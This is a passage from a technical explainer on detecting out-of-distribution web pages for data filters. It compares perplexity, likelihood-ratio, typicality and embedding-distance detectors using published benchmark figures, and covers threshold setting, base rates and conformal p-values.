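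Later projects used CCNet's perplexity scores differently. *CCMatrix* (2019), which searched the web for translated sentences, kept only the low-perplexity pages. According to *SWEb* (2024), RedPajama-V2 ran CCNet on more crawls and let its users choose the threshold.

CCNet's score measures how poorly a 5-gram model trained on Wikipedia predicts a page's text, so as a detector it flags text unlike Wikipedia's. An operator who wants to protect a filter trained on forum answers would have to train that model on those answers instead.

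### Predictable text and familiar text

Even with the right training pages, a token may be hard to predict either because the model has never seen that kind of page or because nobody could predict it, and perplexity doesn't separate the two. For example, if 50 prices are equally plausible for a carved spoon in the spoon catalogue, even a model trained on a thousand craft catalogues can give the right one a probability of only 0.02. Surnames, part numbers and the unexpected words of a poem raise perplexity in the same way. Wenzek and colleagues also saw high perplexity for pages of keyword lists.

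Repetition lowers perplexity. After "Free UK delivery" has appeared ten times, a modern language model predicts the eleventh almost perfectly. In *Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for text generators, web texts that repeated their own opening had a perplexity of 4.14, while ordinary texts averaged about 15. A rule that flags only high perplexity would therefore rate a page of repeated spam as less unusual than a newspaper article.

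A low perplexity score also does not guarantee that the model predicts the text correctly. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a model predicts some long enough sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that has very low perplexity but that the model does not predict correctly.

### What a perplexity filter removed from Common Crawl

Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, tested whether a filter that prefers text resembling an encyclopaedia also removes harmful pages. They divided 5.8 million pages from Common Crawl's snapshot of late 2020 into three equal groups by CCNet-style perplexity, then searched each group for sexual content and hate speech. For sexual content they counted terms from a list taken from adult websites. For hate speech they used another list and two classifiers, HateSonar and DELIMIT.

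The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the share of each kind of page that an operator would remove by discarding the high-perplexity third. Discarding a third at random would remove 33% of each kind.

| Pages flagged for | Low-perplexity third | High-perplexity third | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more sexual terms | 0.42% | 3.11% | 76% |
| 10 or more sexual terms | 0.08% | 1.98% | 90% |
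| 3 or more hate terms | 6.19% | 8.26% | 43% |
| 10 or more hate terms | 1.17% | 1.70% | 49% |
| Hate speech (HateSonar) | 3.47% | 5.09% | 42% |
| Hate speech (DELIMIT) | 5.77% | 5.66% | 36% |

The filter would have removed most of the sexual content, but not much more hate speech than random removal would have. This is probably because many adult pages are strings of keywords, while hateful pages can be fluent prose. HateSonar, for example, flagged debates about racial supremacy. Perplexity correlated only weakly with every detector of sexual content or hate speech.

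The hate-speech figures are rough because term lists often flag innocent pages, both classifiers were trained on text from social media and forums, and the three methods found different examples. But all three give the same general result, so a perplexity filter can't replace a moderation model.

### Comparing two language models

One repair for unpredictable prices and names is to compare two models. A price that is hard for every model to predict says little about whether the page is familiar. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed subtracting this shared difficulty with a second, background model. With p_train for the model of the training pages and p_0 for the background model, the detector score is:

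D(x) = log p_0(x) − log p_train(x) = Σ_t log [ p_0(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)) / p_train(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)) ]

Suppose the training pages are news articles. The news model and the background model both give a spoon's price a probability of 0.02, so that token adds log 1, or 0, to the score. The background model gives the word "sycamore" a probability of 0.01 and the news model gives it 0.002, so this token adds log 5, or 1.61. A token raises the score only if the news model gives it a lower probability than the background model does.

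Ren and colleagues developed the method for bacterial DNA. They found that a sequence's likelihood depended heavily on its proportion of the letters G and C, which quite different classes of bacteria can share. They compare this background to the common function words in a text. To train a background model, they randomly replaced some of the letters in the training sequences, usually 10% to 20%, which destroyed the meaningful patterns but kept the general statistics. Using the likelihood ratio raised AUROC for detecting new classes of bacteria from 0.626 to 0.755, which still leaves many errors.

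For text, an existing language model can serve as the background. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a general model on familiar text and used the original as p_0. The table gives AUROC for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. "Likelihood" means the probability the original model gives the whole text, with no correction for length.

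| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup postings | Sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup postings | Whole film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests with 5 purposes | Requests with 2 other purposes | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Requests with 150 purposes | Requests outside those purposes | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Genuine emails (Enron) | Spam emails | 0.721 | 0.991 |
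| Genuine text messages | Spam text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The 0.008 in the first row comes from differences in text length. Every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text, so the long newsgroup postings looked more unusual than the short review sentences. Perplexity divides by the number of tokens, which removes most of this effect, so the first row exaggerates the ratio's advantage over a perplexity filter.

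The last row shows a weakness of the ratio. Zhang and colleagues note that it assumes unfamiliar text is still natural language, but spammers deliberately misspell words to evade filters. If both models assign a misspelt message equally low probability, the two values cancel. Like the quality filter that gave the spoon catalogue 0.99, the detector does not measure how rare a text is in absolute terms. Fine-tuning the background model on known spam raised AUROC for the text messages to 1.000, but an operator seldom has examples of the unusual pages the detector will encounter.

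The ratio can also fail on very short texts. For a model tuned to solve mathematics problems, the ratio on the question alone distinguished mathematics questions from reading-test questions with an AUROC of only 0.21, far worse than guessing. The AUROC rose to 0.74 when the model wrote an answer and the ratio was calculated on that answer, given the question. A page with only a few words left after extraction may provide just as little evidence.

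In an independent test, the method was less reliable when the unfamiliar text resembled the familiar text. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, calculated the ratio with two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. With newsgroup postings as the familiar text, AUROC was above 0.99 for each of four other collections. But when one section of a news collection was familiar and the other sections were not, AUROC fell to between 0.73 and 0.82. A threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar articles would also have flagged at least two-thirds of the familiar ones.

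Some of this difficulty comes from the labels. Shaheen and Mendelson built their own detector, which tracks features inside the model, and looked at the technology stories it most confidently accepted as business news. Most were about company earnings or markets, so calling them unfamiliar was questionable. Ambiguous labels can't explain all of the ratio's errors, though, because the detector still did better than the ratio on this collection, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.98.

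Similar corrections help detect AI-written text. Detectors treat low perplexity as evidence that a machine wrote the text, but formal human writing is also predictable, so they wrongly flag it. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) added a comparison with a model of human text, and AUROC on *New York Times* articles rose from 0.838 to 0.992. But the correction made the detector worse at recognising text from different AI systems.

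### What the ratio costs

The operator needs both models and enough of the evaluation model's training pages to fine-tune one of the models. A quality classifier built from a language model usually can't serve as one of these models, because its final layer outputs a score instead of token probabilities.

Each page then has to pass through two language models. For a 512-token text, two models with 7 billion parameters each perform about 7 trillion multiplications, about 70 times as many as the 200-million-parameter embedding model in the earlier example. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) call such methods "computationally prohibitive" and object that they assume the base model covers every anomaly.

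Whether the ratio takes too much computation depends on how large a model it needs. In Shaheen and Mendelson's tests, it worked about as well with 2 billion parameters as with 9 billion. A model can probably be too small, though, since an earlier study using the much smaller GPT-2 found that the ratio did worse than a rival method. An operator could run the ratio only on pages flagged as doubtful by a detector that needs less computation.

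### Flagging text that is too predictable

The second repair deals with repeated spam. It relies on the fact that the most probable outcome may almost never happen. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts. Nearly all sequences contain some tails, usually around ten, because there are so many ways to arrange them.

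Sequences of this ordinary kind form the typical set. A sequence of N outcomes belongs to it if its average surprise is close to the expected surprise, H, which is the entropy of the distribution:

| −(1/N) log p(x_1, …, x_N) − H | ≤ ε

For the coin, H is 0.325. A sequence of 100 flips with ten tails has exactly this average surprise, while 100 heads has an average of 0.105, so a small ε excludes the all-heads sequence.

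Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this definition into a detector. They wanted to explain why a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers. Their test flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. For pages of varying length, a natural version uses perplexity:

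D(x) = | log perplexity(x) − h |

Here h is the average log perplexity of the training pages. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reports that GPT-2 gives ordinary web text a perplexity of about 25, highly repetitive text a far lower one, and near-random text a far higher one. If h is log 25, a page of repeated spam with a perplexity of 4 gets a detector score of 1.83, garbled text with a perplexity of 150 gets 1.79, and an article with a perplexity of 40 gets 0.47. A threshold of 1.5 would flag the spam and the garbled text and accept the article.

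The test needs one language model, the value of h and some held-out pages for choosing the threshold. Each page requires one perplexity calculation and one subtraction, which take a few milliseconds with a 5-gram model. However, a 5-gram model predicts each token from only the previous four, so it can't detect that a whole paragraph has appeared before. Detecting long repetitions requires either a model that uses more context or the Gopher rules, which take less compute.

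The published results are for images, and mostly for batches. When the animal and vehicle photographs were the familiar data, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number pictures and all batches of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of familiar batches. Web pages usually arrive one at a time. An operator could test ten pages from the same site together, but they share a template and an author, so they provide less evidence than ten independent pages. One strange page among nine ordinary ones might also go unnoticed.

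The test still failed in some cases with larger batches. One model trained on pictures of clothing gave pictures of letters almost exactly the same range of likelihoods as pictures of clothing, and the test flagged only 1% of letter batches of 25. Similarly, a page on a new subject could be as predictable to a language model as its training pages. Averaging can also hide strange passages, as it does with embeddings. If half of a page's tokens have a perplexity of 4 and the other half 156, the whole page has a perplexity of 25 and looks typical unless the operator scores it in chunks.

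The test doesn't solve the catalogue's problem either. The catalogue's prices may still push its perplexity above the upper limit, even if the evaluation model was trained on many shops. A single h also describes a mixed collection as badly as a single mean embedding does.

### Typicality in embedding space

Recent work applies the idea to embeddings instead of token probabilities. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, train a small model on the embeddings of familiar inputs to estimate how steeply the probability density changes around a new embedding and how sharply it curves there. The ratio of the two stays fairly constant for familiar inputs, so the detector flags inputs whose ratio is unusually high or low. It trains in two minutes on one graphics processor and adds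 5.4 milliseconds per input to the running time of the model that produces the embeddings.

On images and short texts, the more complicated test's advantage over plain Mahalanobis distance varied with the data when the embeddings came from weaker models, and almost disappeared with stronger ones. An operator with a good embedding model therefore has little reason to prefer the more complicated test.

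Ganguly and colleagues' safety detector learns what is typical from about 40,000 harmless prompts, using three embedding models and the distances between neighbouring prompts, and treats anything atypical as a possible threat. At a threshold that caught 95% of the offensive posts in one collection, it wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best rival method. But the harmless prompts were instructions to an AI assistant, while the offensive posts came from social media. The detector may have separated the two largely by style, in which case it might also flag harmless social media posts.

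## How well detectors work and what they cannot know

A detector can be nearly perfect in one test and no better than chance in another, depending mainly on how much, and in what way, the unfamiliar inputs differ from the familiar ones. The three studies closest to the web-page problem used headlines, reviews, newsgroup posts and scanned documents, but no whole web pages. Their results therefore show where detectors tend to fail, but not what error rates to expect on crawled pages.

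### Eight detectors on headlines, reviews and posts

*Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran et al., 2023) compares eight detectors that an operator can add to a trained classifier without retraining it. The researchers fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to sort HuffPost news headlines into seven categories, then gave it other kinds of text. The table shows FPR95, the share of unfamiliar texts accepted, for four of the detectors. ViM combines a text's embedding with the classifier's logits.

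| Unfamiliar text | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | Nearest neighbours | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines in ten other categories | 82.3% | 75.2% | 73.9% | 71.5% |
| Tweets | 77.3% | 55.7% | 34.4% | 57.8% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 61.3% | 35.8% | 22.1% | 23.7% |
| Reviews of businesses | 21.5% | 7.1% | 2.2% | 63.3% |
| Whole film reviews | 19.6% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 86.5% |
| Text in other languages | 29.3% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 13.2% |
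| Random words from familiar headlines | 91.3% | 89.0% | 85.7% | 88.9% |

The nearest-neighbour detector caught almost everything far from the training data, including 98.6% of the foreign-language texts. But even the best detector caught fewer than three in ten headlines from the other categories, which are closer to the training data (near OOD).

The last row shows a more worrying failure. Baran and colleagues made fake headlines by drawing random words from the real headlines in each familiar category. A person would reject these at once, but every detector accepted at least 85% of them. They conclude that the classifier still treats a text much like an unordered collection of words. An extractor that reads straight across two columns produces a similar jumble, and these detectors would probably accept it.

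AUROC alone can mislead. On whole film reviews, ViM had an AUROC of 0.906 but accepted 86.5% of the reviews at the usual threshold. The researchers suspect that ViM works poorly when a classifier trained on short texts is given long ones. The headlines averaged 10 words and the reviews 231. Results also varied between training runs. The softmax detector's FPR95 on the same reviews had a standard deviation of 18.8 percentage points across five runs, so an operator who retrains an evaluation model has to test its detector again.

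A second experiment used newsgroup posts, which averaged between 219 and 407 words and so were closer in length to web pages. The classifier learned to distinguish groups within one broad subject (computing, politics or sport) and then received posts on another. ViM accepted between 6% and 16% of the unfamiliar posts, nearest neighbours between 12% and 36%, and the softmax detector between 28% and 61%. These subjects are very different, and more similar ones would be harder to separate.

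When the classifier was trained on single sentences from film reviews, all eight detectors failed on whole reviews, accepting at least 77% of them.

### Why detectors catch different shifts

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports that a perplexity detector had an AUROC of 0.979 on the same two collections, compared with 0.662 for the softmax detector. The perplexity detector did better on eleven of twelve pairs of collections that differed mainly in source or style.

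The softmax detector instead did better than perplexity when the unfamiliar texts belonged to new classes. With five HuffPost categories familiar and 36 others unfamiliar, the softmax detector had an AUROC of 0.789 and perplexity had 0.602. With four classes of encyclopaedia entry familiar and ten unfamiliar, the softmax detector had 0.888 and perplexity had 0.754.

Arora and colleagues explain this by splitting a text's features into two independent groups. The semantic features, s, bear on the label, and the background features, b, do not. By Bayes' rule, the probability of label y is then:

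p(y | x) ∝ p(b | y) · p(s | y) · p(y) ∝ p(s | y) · p(y)

The term p(b | y) drops out because it is the same for every label. An ideal classifier's probabilities therefore don't change when background features change, however large the change. A language model estimates the probability of the whole text, so background changes affect its estimate even when they are unrelated to the label.

In one experiment, researchers added unrelated passages of 25 to 200 words to sentences from film reviews. They used Wikipedia passages for the familiar texts and online comments for the unfamiliar ones. Longer passages made perplexity better at telling the two groups apart but affected the softmax detector much less. Leftover menus and cookie notices could similarly make a perplexity detector flag pages for their clutter.

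Both detectors did poorly on small, deliberate changes. In one collection, people had edited film reviews as little as possible to reverse their verdict. The AUROC for separating the edited reviews from the originals was 0.535 for perplexity and 0.637 for the softmax detector. Both could just as easily miss a one-word change to a medical recommendation on a web page.

### What layout adds

A web page also has a layout, which text-only tests leave out. In *A Critical Analysis of Document Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Gu, Ming and colleagues (2023) studied how layout affects detection in scanned documents. They trained classifiers on 12 document types, such as invoices, memos and CVs. The near-OOD documents were four other types from the same collection: letters, forms, scientific reports and presentations. The far-OOD documents were scientific posters and shop receipts.

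The table gives average AUROC for RoBERTa, which reads only the words, and LayoutLMv3, which also takes in their positions and the page image.

| Detector | RoBERTa, near | LayoutLMv3, near | RoBERTa, far | LayoutLMv3, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.728 | 0.682 | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| Energy | 0.778 | 0.874 | 0.814 | 0.958 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.880 | 0.941 | 0.945 | 0.978 |

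Distance worked better than either output-based score for both models, and layout information improved it further. Before fine-tuning, embeddings from RoBERTa, a text-only model, separated receipts from the familiar documents with an AUROC of 0.730, compared with 0.971 for an image model. A receipt, like the spoon catalogue, is largely a list of items and prices, and much of what makes it distinctive is its appearance, which a text-only model can miss.

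A crawler that renders pages could record where each word appears and give those positions to a detector. But if the evaluation model receives just the extracted text, an unusual layout can affect its score only through extraction errors, so a detector that uses layout might flag pages that the model would have scored accurately.

### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a better formula could not fix these failures. An uncertainty score measures how clearly one of the known labels fits an input, and a distance score measures how unusual the input's features are. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different population, which is what an operator wants to know.

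Li and colleagues' first objection to distance-based detection is that a classifier needs to learn only the features that separate its own classes, and an unfamiliar input may share those features. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks to 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The classifier had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so the dogs' embeddings fell among the cats', and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Similarly, a classifier that separates news from forum threads could place a shop page full of customer comments among the threads.

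Li and colleagues measured how much of the information needed to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones is missing from a model's embeddings. They built an "oracle" for four models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on the embeddings of both familiar and unfamiliar images, so it has information no real detector has. Even so, it couldn't separate the two groups cleanly on the harder collections. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as irreducible because the embeddings of the two groups overlap.

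A second experiment examined information that the embeddings do contain. The researchers used both groups of images to find the most useful directions in the embedding space, then calculated Mahalanobis distance using only those directions. On one collection of unfamiliar images, AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But for one of the models, the directions that worked best for that collection made detection worse for pictures of textures and wildlife. An operator who doesn't know what unusual inputs will arrive can't choose the right directions beforehand.

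The oracle gives only a rough upper limit on detector performance, because it draws a flat boundary and a nearest-neighbour detector can follow a curved one. Arora and colleagues also trained an oracle, using word counts from a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar HuffPost headlines. Its AUROC was 0.720, below the 0.789 of the softmax detector, which was trained without unfamiliar headlines. The overlap was also measured at only one layer of one model, and other layers may separate the groups better.

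Uncertainty scores can lead to two kinds of error. They can flag familiar inputs that are ambiguous, such as photographs that show several of ImageNet's categories at once. When only these photographs were compared with unfamiliar ones, the output-based detectors had an AUROC of around 0.6. They can also miss unfamiliar inputs, because classifiers are often confident about inputs that fit none of their labels. Across 14 image models and three unfamiliar collections, the softmax detector had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and the averages for maximum logit, entropy and energy were all above 60%.

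Li and colleagues found the same problem in language. They used a classifier trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Its training data was MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from many genres. On SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, the four output-based detectors accepted at least 95% of the pairs. At the same threshold, they accepted 95% of familiar pairs, so they did no better than chance. On QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, the paper reports that they accepted more than 92% in its text but 83% to 88% in its table.

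The classifier's confidence on SNLI may have been justified. Arora and colleagues trained another classifier on MNLI, and its accuracy fell only from 84.8% on MNLI to 80.4% on SNLI. A detector that flagged every SNLI pair would have held back mostly correct answers.

### Remedies that leave the problem in place

Li and colleagues then tested the usual remedies and found that adding a distance score to an uncertainty score helped some models recognise textures but brought no clear gain on the other two collections. If the embeddings of two groups overlap, their logits overlap too, because the classifier calculates logits from the embeddings.

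Outlier exposure improved the detection of most new kinds of image, but not handwritten digits. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects photographed or processed differently. Training a model to make low-confidence predictions on a wide range of inputs can lower its confidence on some that it would have classified correctly. A quality filter trained this way might get worse at scoring good pages from sites with an unusual style.

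The researchers trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a "none of these" class. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to that class, but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

One argument against ensembles and related methods is that as familiar training data accumulates, the plausible models disagree less, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as common. In a test with three image classes, detection did worsen as the training set grew. But the models in that test differed only in a linear layer on top of fixed embeddings, and such models disagree little anyway, so the result doesn't rule out ensembles of separately trained networks.

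A model of the familiar data's probability density, p(x), may seem to avoid these problems because it has no labels to confuse matters. By Bayes' rule, however, the odds that an input is OOD depend on a ratio:

p(OOD | x) / p(familiar | x) ∝ p(x | OOD) / p(x)

Knowing p(x) gives only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar numbers drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar numbers from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A very inaccurate density model, centred far below 0, rates the larger of any two numbers as more unusual and gets 0.921. Its advantage depends entirely on where the unfamiliar numbers lie. If they centred on −2 instead, its AUROC would be 0.079, while the perfect density model would still get 0.855.

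The same conflict appeared with real images, where a density model of ImageNet embeddings detected unfamiliar images better after the researchers deliberately worsened it. Testing for typicality still requires choosing what to measure. For example, the central point of a high-dimensional normal distribution is highly atypical in its distance from the centre but perfectly typical in the average of its coordinates.

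### How far the argument reaches

A score that doesn't directly measure how unfamiliar a page is can still be useful if it usually tracks unfamiliarity. In the tests of Baran and colleagues, nearest neighbours accepted only 0.2% of whole film reviews and 1.4% of foreign-language texts, and a crawl contains plenty of material that differs this plainly from a filter's training pages. For practical purposes, then, Li and colleagues go too far when they call the use of classifiers to detect unfamiliar inputs "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix". Their argument is stronger for near-OOD pages, which simple rules are also least likely to catch.

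Larger models with broader pretraining also help, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. With the softmax detector, a small image model accepted 83% of images from the hardest collection, while the largest model, trained on internet-scale data, accepted 56%. Even for that model, the oracle's error exceeded 5%. Some of the apparent progress comes from pretraining on the supposedly unfamiliar categories, because detection improved sharply for models whose earlier training had included them. A web-pretrained language model's training data probably includes many craft catalogues, even if the training data for the filter built on it does not.

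More pretraining data doesn't help equally with every shift. Gu and colleagues pretrained models on up to about 11 million scanned documents and measured detection before any fine-tuning. The extra data made posters and receipts much easier to detect, but hardly helped with new types of document from the familiar collection. Arora and colleagues found a similar pattern with a classifier about three times as large. It was much better at detecting a change of review site, but still detected new categories of news about as poorly as before.

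The argument also assumes that the detector was built without any information about the unfamiliar inputs, but the operator of a web filter usually has a large sample of them in the crawl. A separate classifier trained to distinguish the filter's training pages from crawled pages estimates how much more common a page's features are in the crawl than in the training pages. This is close to the ratio that Li and colleagues say a detector should estimate. DCLM uses the same kind of comparison as a quality score, and both methods have the same weakness with pages too rare to appear in either sample.

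### Whether a flag predicts a wrong score

Even if a detector perfectly identifies pages from a different population, an operator may still not know whether to trust the evaluation model's score. A detector used to make that decision should be judged by the scoring errors it catches and the accurate scores it holds back.

A detector can identify every out-of-distribution (OOD) input and still be no better than random flagging at catching a classifier's errors. The film-review classifier in the study by Arora and colleagues was about as accurate on business reviews as on film-review sentences. In a batch of 500 of each, it would make about 31 errors on the film-review sentences and 28 on the business reviews. A perfect OOD detector would flag only the 500 business reviews and catch about 28 of the 59 errors, while flagging half the batch at random would catch about 30.

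A perfect detector would be valuable in other cases. The same team's sentence-pair classifier, trained on SNLI, did much worse on another collection, RTE. In a mixture of 500 pairs from each collection, a detector that flagged every RTE pair and no SNLI pairs would catch about 163 of the classifier's 212 errors (77%), but it would also hold back 337 correct answers.

The table lists all twelve pairs of collections that differ in source or style, ordered by how much accuracy fell. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, IMDB contains whole film reviews, and Yelp contains business reviews. The other three collections contain sentence pairs.

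| Training text | New text | Perplexity AUROC | Softmax AUROC | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | RTE | 0.946 | 0.787 | −22.6 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 0.967 | 0.756 | −12.2 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 0.989 | 0.859 | −9.3 |
| MNLI | RTE | 0.680 | 0.765 | −8.3 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.969 | 0.826 | −6.3 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 0.866 | 0.618 | −5.0 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 0.757 | 0.561 | −4.4 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 0.979 | 0.662 | −1.8 |
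| IMDB | Yelp | 0.779 | 0.671 | −0.1 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 0.987 | 0.575 | +0.6 |
| RTE | MNLI | 0.814 | 0.555 | +2.2 |
| RTE | SNLI | 0.812 | 0.451 | +6.9 |

Perplexity detects unfamiliar text better than the softmax detector in every row but one. However, its AUROC is only weakly related to the classifier's loss of accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.83 for the softmax detector. The softmax detector scores poorly in a standard OOD test partly because it raises few flags when the classifier remains accurate. Arora and colleagues note that a well-calibrated classifier should be confident about unfamiliar texts that it labels correctly.

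Twelve pairs from six classifiers are a small sample. Because the figures are averages over whole collections, they also don't show that the individual texts with low confidence are the ones the classifier gets wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel's results on newsgroup postings do support that, since the top probability identified mistakes better than it identified unfamiliar subjects.

Confidence is a poor detector, however, when a classifier relies on a misleading cue. The HANS test collection contains sentence pairs that share many words although the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Classifiers often treat shared words as a sign that the second sentence follows, so they can be confidently wrong. The softmax detector was near chance on these pairs, with an AUROC of 0.550, while perplexity reached 0.983 because the sentences follow rigid templates. An unfamiliarity detector can therefore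 catch some errors that the evaluation model's confidence would not reveal.

### Distance and error in classifiers of AI-written text

Classifiers that label text as human- or machine-written offer another test, because new language models keep changing the text these classifiers have to judge. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained five such classifiers on answers from people and ChatGPT, tested them on answers from five other language models, and measured how far each model's answers lay from ChatGPT's in an embedding space.

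Language models more distant from ChatGPT tended to cause smaller drops in AUROC, the opposite of what would happen if distance predicted error. Across three measures of distance and two sets of questions, all six rank correlations between distance and drop were negative, from −0.30 to −0.44. Two Qwen models were closest to ChatGPT on all three measures and caused some of the largest drops. The researchers suggest that close imitations confuse a classifier more than distant ones. This remains a hypothesis because only one of the six correlations was statistically significant. The drops were also mostly small, and the five language models provide only five different distances, regardless of how many classifiers were tested.

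Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026, *Hitting a Moving Target*) found the opposite pattern in sentences from scientific abstracts. An AI-text classifier trained on one language model's sentences was better at recognising another's when the two models were more alike, with a correlation of 0.755. They measured similarity by how often a simple classifier confused the two models' sentences. They call the evidence suggestive because comparisons between particular models are noisy.

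The two results don't directly contradict each other. Baidya and colleagues measured the change in a classifier's whole ranking, while Ren and colleagues measured the share of AI-written sentences caught at a fixed threshold. The two studies also used different texts, embeddings and distance measures. Together, the results don't give an operator a dependable rule for converting distance into expected error.

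The same shift can affect two models very differently. When Baidya and colleagues moved their classifiers to a second set of questions, one built on DeBERTa fell to an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.61, while one built on ELECTRA stayed between 0.91 and 0.97. A detector that looks only at the text would give the same warning for both, so a useful prediction of error has to take account of the model doing the scoring.

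Errors can also increase as writing gradually changes. Ren and colleagues trained a classifier on abstracts from 2010 and tested it on later ones known to be written by humans. It recognised 85.9% of the human sentences from 2010, but only 73.4% of those from 2020. Scientific writing had changed over the decade, but many of the mislabelled sentences were probably unremarkable on their own. A detector that examines one page at a time could miss this kind of drift while the evaluation model becomes steadily less reliable.

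An operator can directly measure how flags relate to scoring errors by having people score random samples of flagged and unflagged pages, then comparing the evaluation model's error rate in each group. With 200 pages per group, a difference between error rates of 30% and 10% would be clear, but one between 12% and 10% could easily be due to chance. The unflagged sample matters as much as the flagged one because it reveals errors the detector missed, such as a moderation model's mistakes on ordinary news reports of violence. If the two groups have similar error rates, the detector may still be finding unusual pages, but a flag is no reason to distrust a page's score.

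## Setting the threshold and keeping it valid

An operator needs a threshold to turn detector scores into decisions. A looser threshold catches more OOD pages but also flags more ordinary ones. When OOD pages are rare, even a low false-flag rate can mean that most flags are wrong.

### Base rates

Suppose a crawl contains 1,000,000 pages and 20,000 of them, or 2%, are OOD. The table compares two thresholds for the same detector.

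| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution pages flagged | 49,000 (5%) | 9,800 (1%) |
| OOD pages flagged | 12,000 (60%) | 6,000 (30%) |
| All flags | 61,000 | 15,800 |
| Share of flags that are OOD | 20% | 38% |
| OOD pages missed | 8,000 | 14,000 |

Most flags are false at both thresholds. If π is the share of pages that are OOD, c the share of OOD pages caught and f the false-flag rate, the share of flags that are correct is:

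πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

If the false-flag rate f stayed at 5%, only 29% of the detector's flags would be correct even if it caught every OOD page. Lowering f helps more. If the detector still caught 30% of OOD pages, half its flags would be correct once f fell to about 0.6%.

This problem doesn't show up in a test with equal numbers of both kinds of page, where 92% of the looser threshold's flags would be correct. The right threshold for a real crawl also depends on what happens to flagged pages, since a needless review usually does less harm than losing a valid page.

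### The danger of an untuned cutoff

Some systems set the threshold at a round number that merely seems cautious. In *RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026), a classifier sorts photographs of steel surfaces into six kinds of defect, and the system sends an image to a human inspector if the classifier's top probability is below 0.90. A second rule covers near-ties between two classes, but it flagged no additional images.

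The classifier labelled 268 of 270 test images correctly, but the system sent 237 of the 270 (87.8%) to review. Of those 237, 223 had a top probability between 0.60 and 0.90, and the classifier had labelled them all correctly. Both errors were among the other 14, which had a top probability below 0.60.

A cutoff of 0.60 would have caught both errors with only 14 reviews. But two errors are too few to justify that cutoff either, and choosing it from the test images would overstate the results. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya recommend recalibrating on separate, representative data.

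This classifier was underconfident. Its top probability averaged 80% on the 223 images it got entirely right. With an overconfident model, such as Hendrycks and Gimpel's part-of-speech classifier, most words from unfamiliar weblogs would probably pass the same cutoff.

### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value shows where a new page's detector score falls among the scores of n calibration pages:

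p = (1 + number of calibration pages at least as unusual) / (n + 1)

Suppose the calibration set has 999 pages and 19 of them score at least as high as the spoon catalogue. The catalogue's p-value is then 20/1,000, or 0.02, so a system that flags pages with p-values of 0.05 or less would flag it. The added 1 in the formula prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite calibration set could justify.

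*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies what these values guarantee. An in-distribution page has at most a 5% chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less, and the same holds for any other cutoff and any detector.

The guarantee requires the new page and the calibration pages to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the pages is equally likely. Random draws from one population satisfy this. An ordinary new page is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in a ranking with the 999 calibration pages, so it has a 5% chance of being among the 50 most unusual. *ConfHit* (2026) adds that the detector's training must be independent of the calibration data. Otherwise the detector may score the calibration pages as less unusual than new pages.

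A p-value of 0.02 doesn't mean the catalogue has a 2% chance of being ordinary. In the example crawl, 80% of the pages flagged at a cutoff of 0.05 are ordinary. The guarantee also doesn't cover how many OOD pages the detector catches. A detector that assigned random scores would have valid p-values but would catch only 5% of OOD pages at that cutoff.

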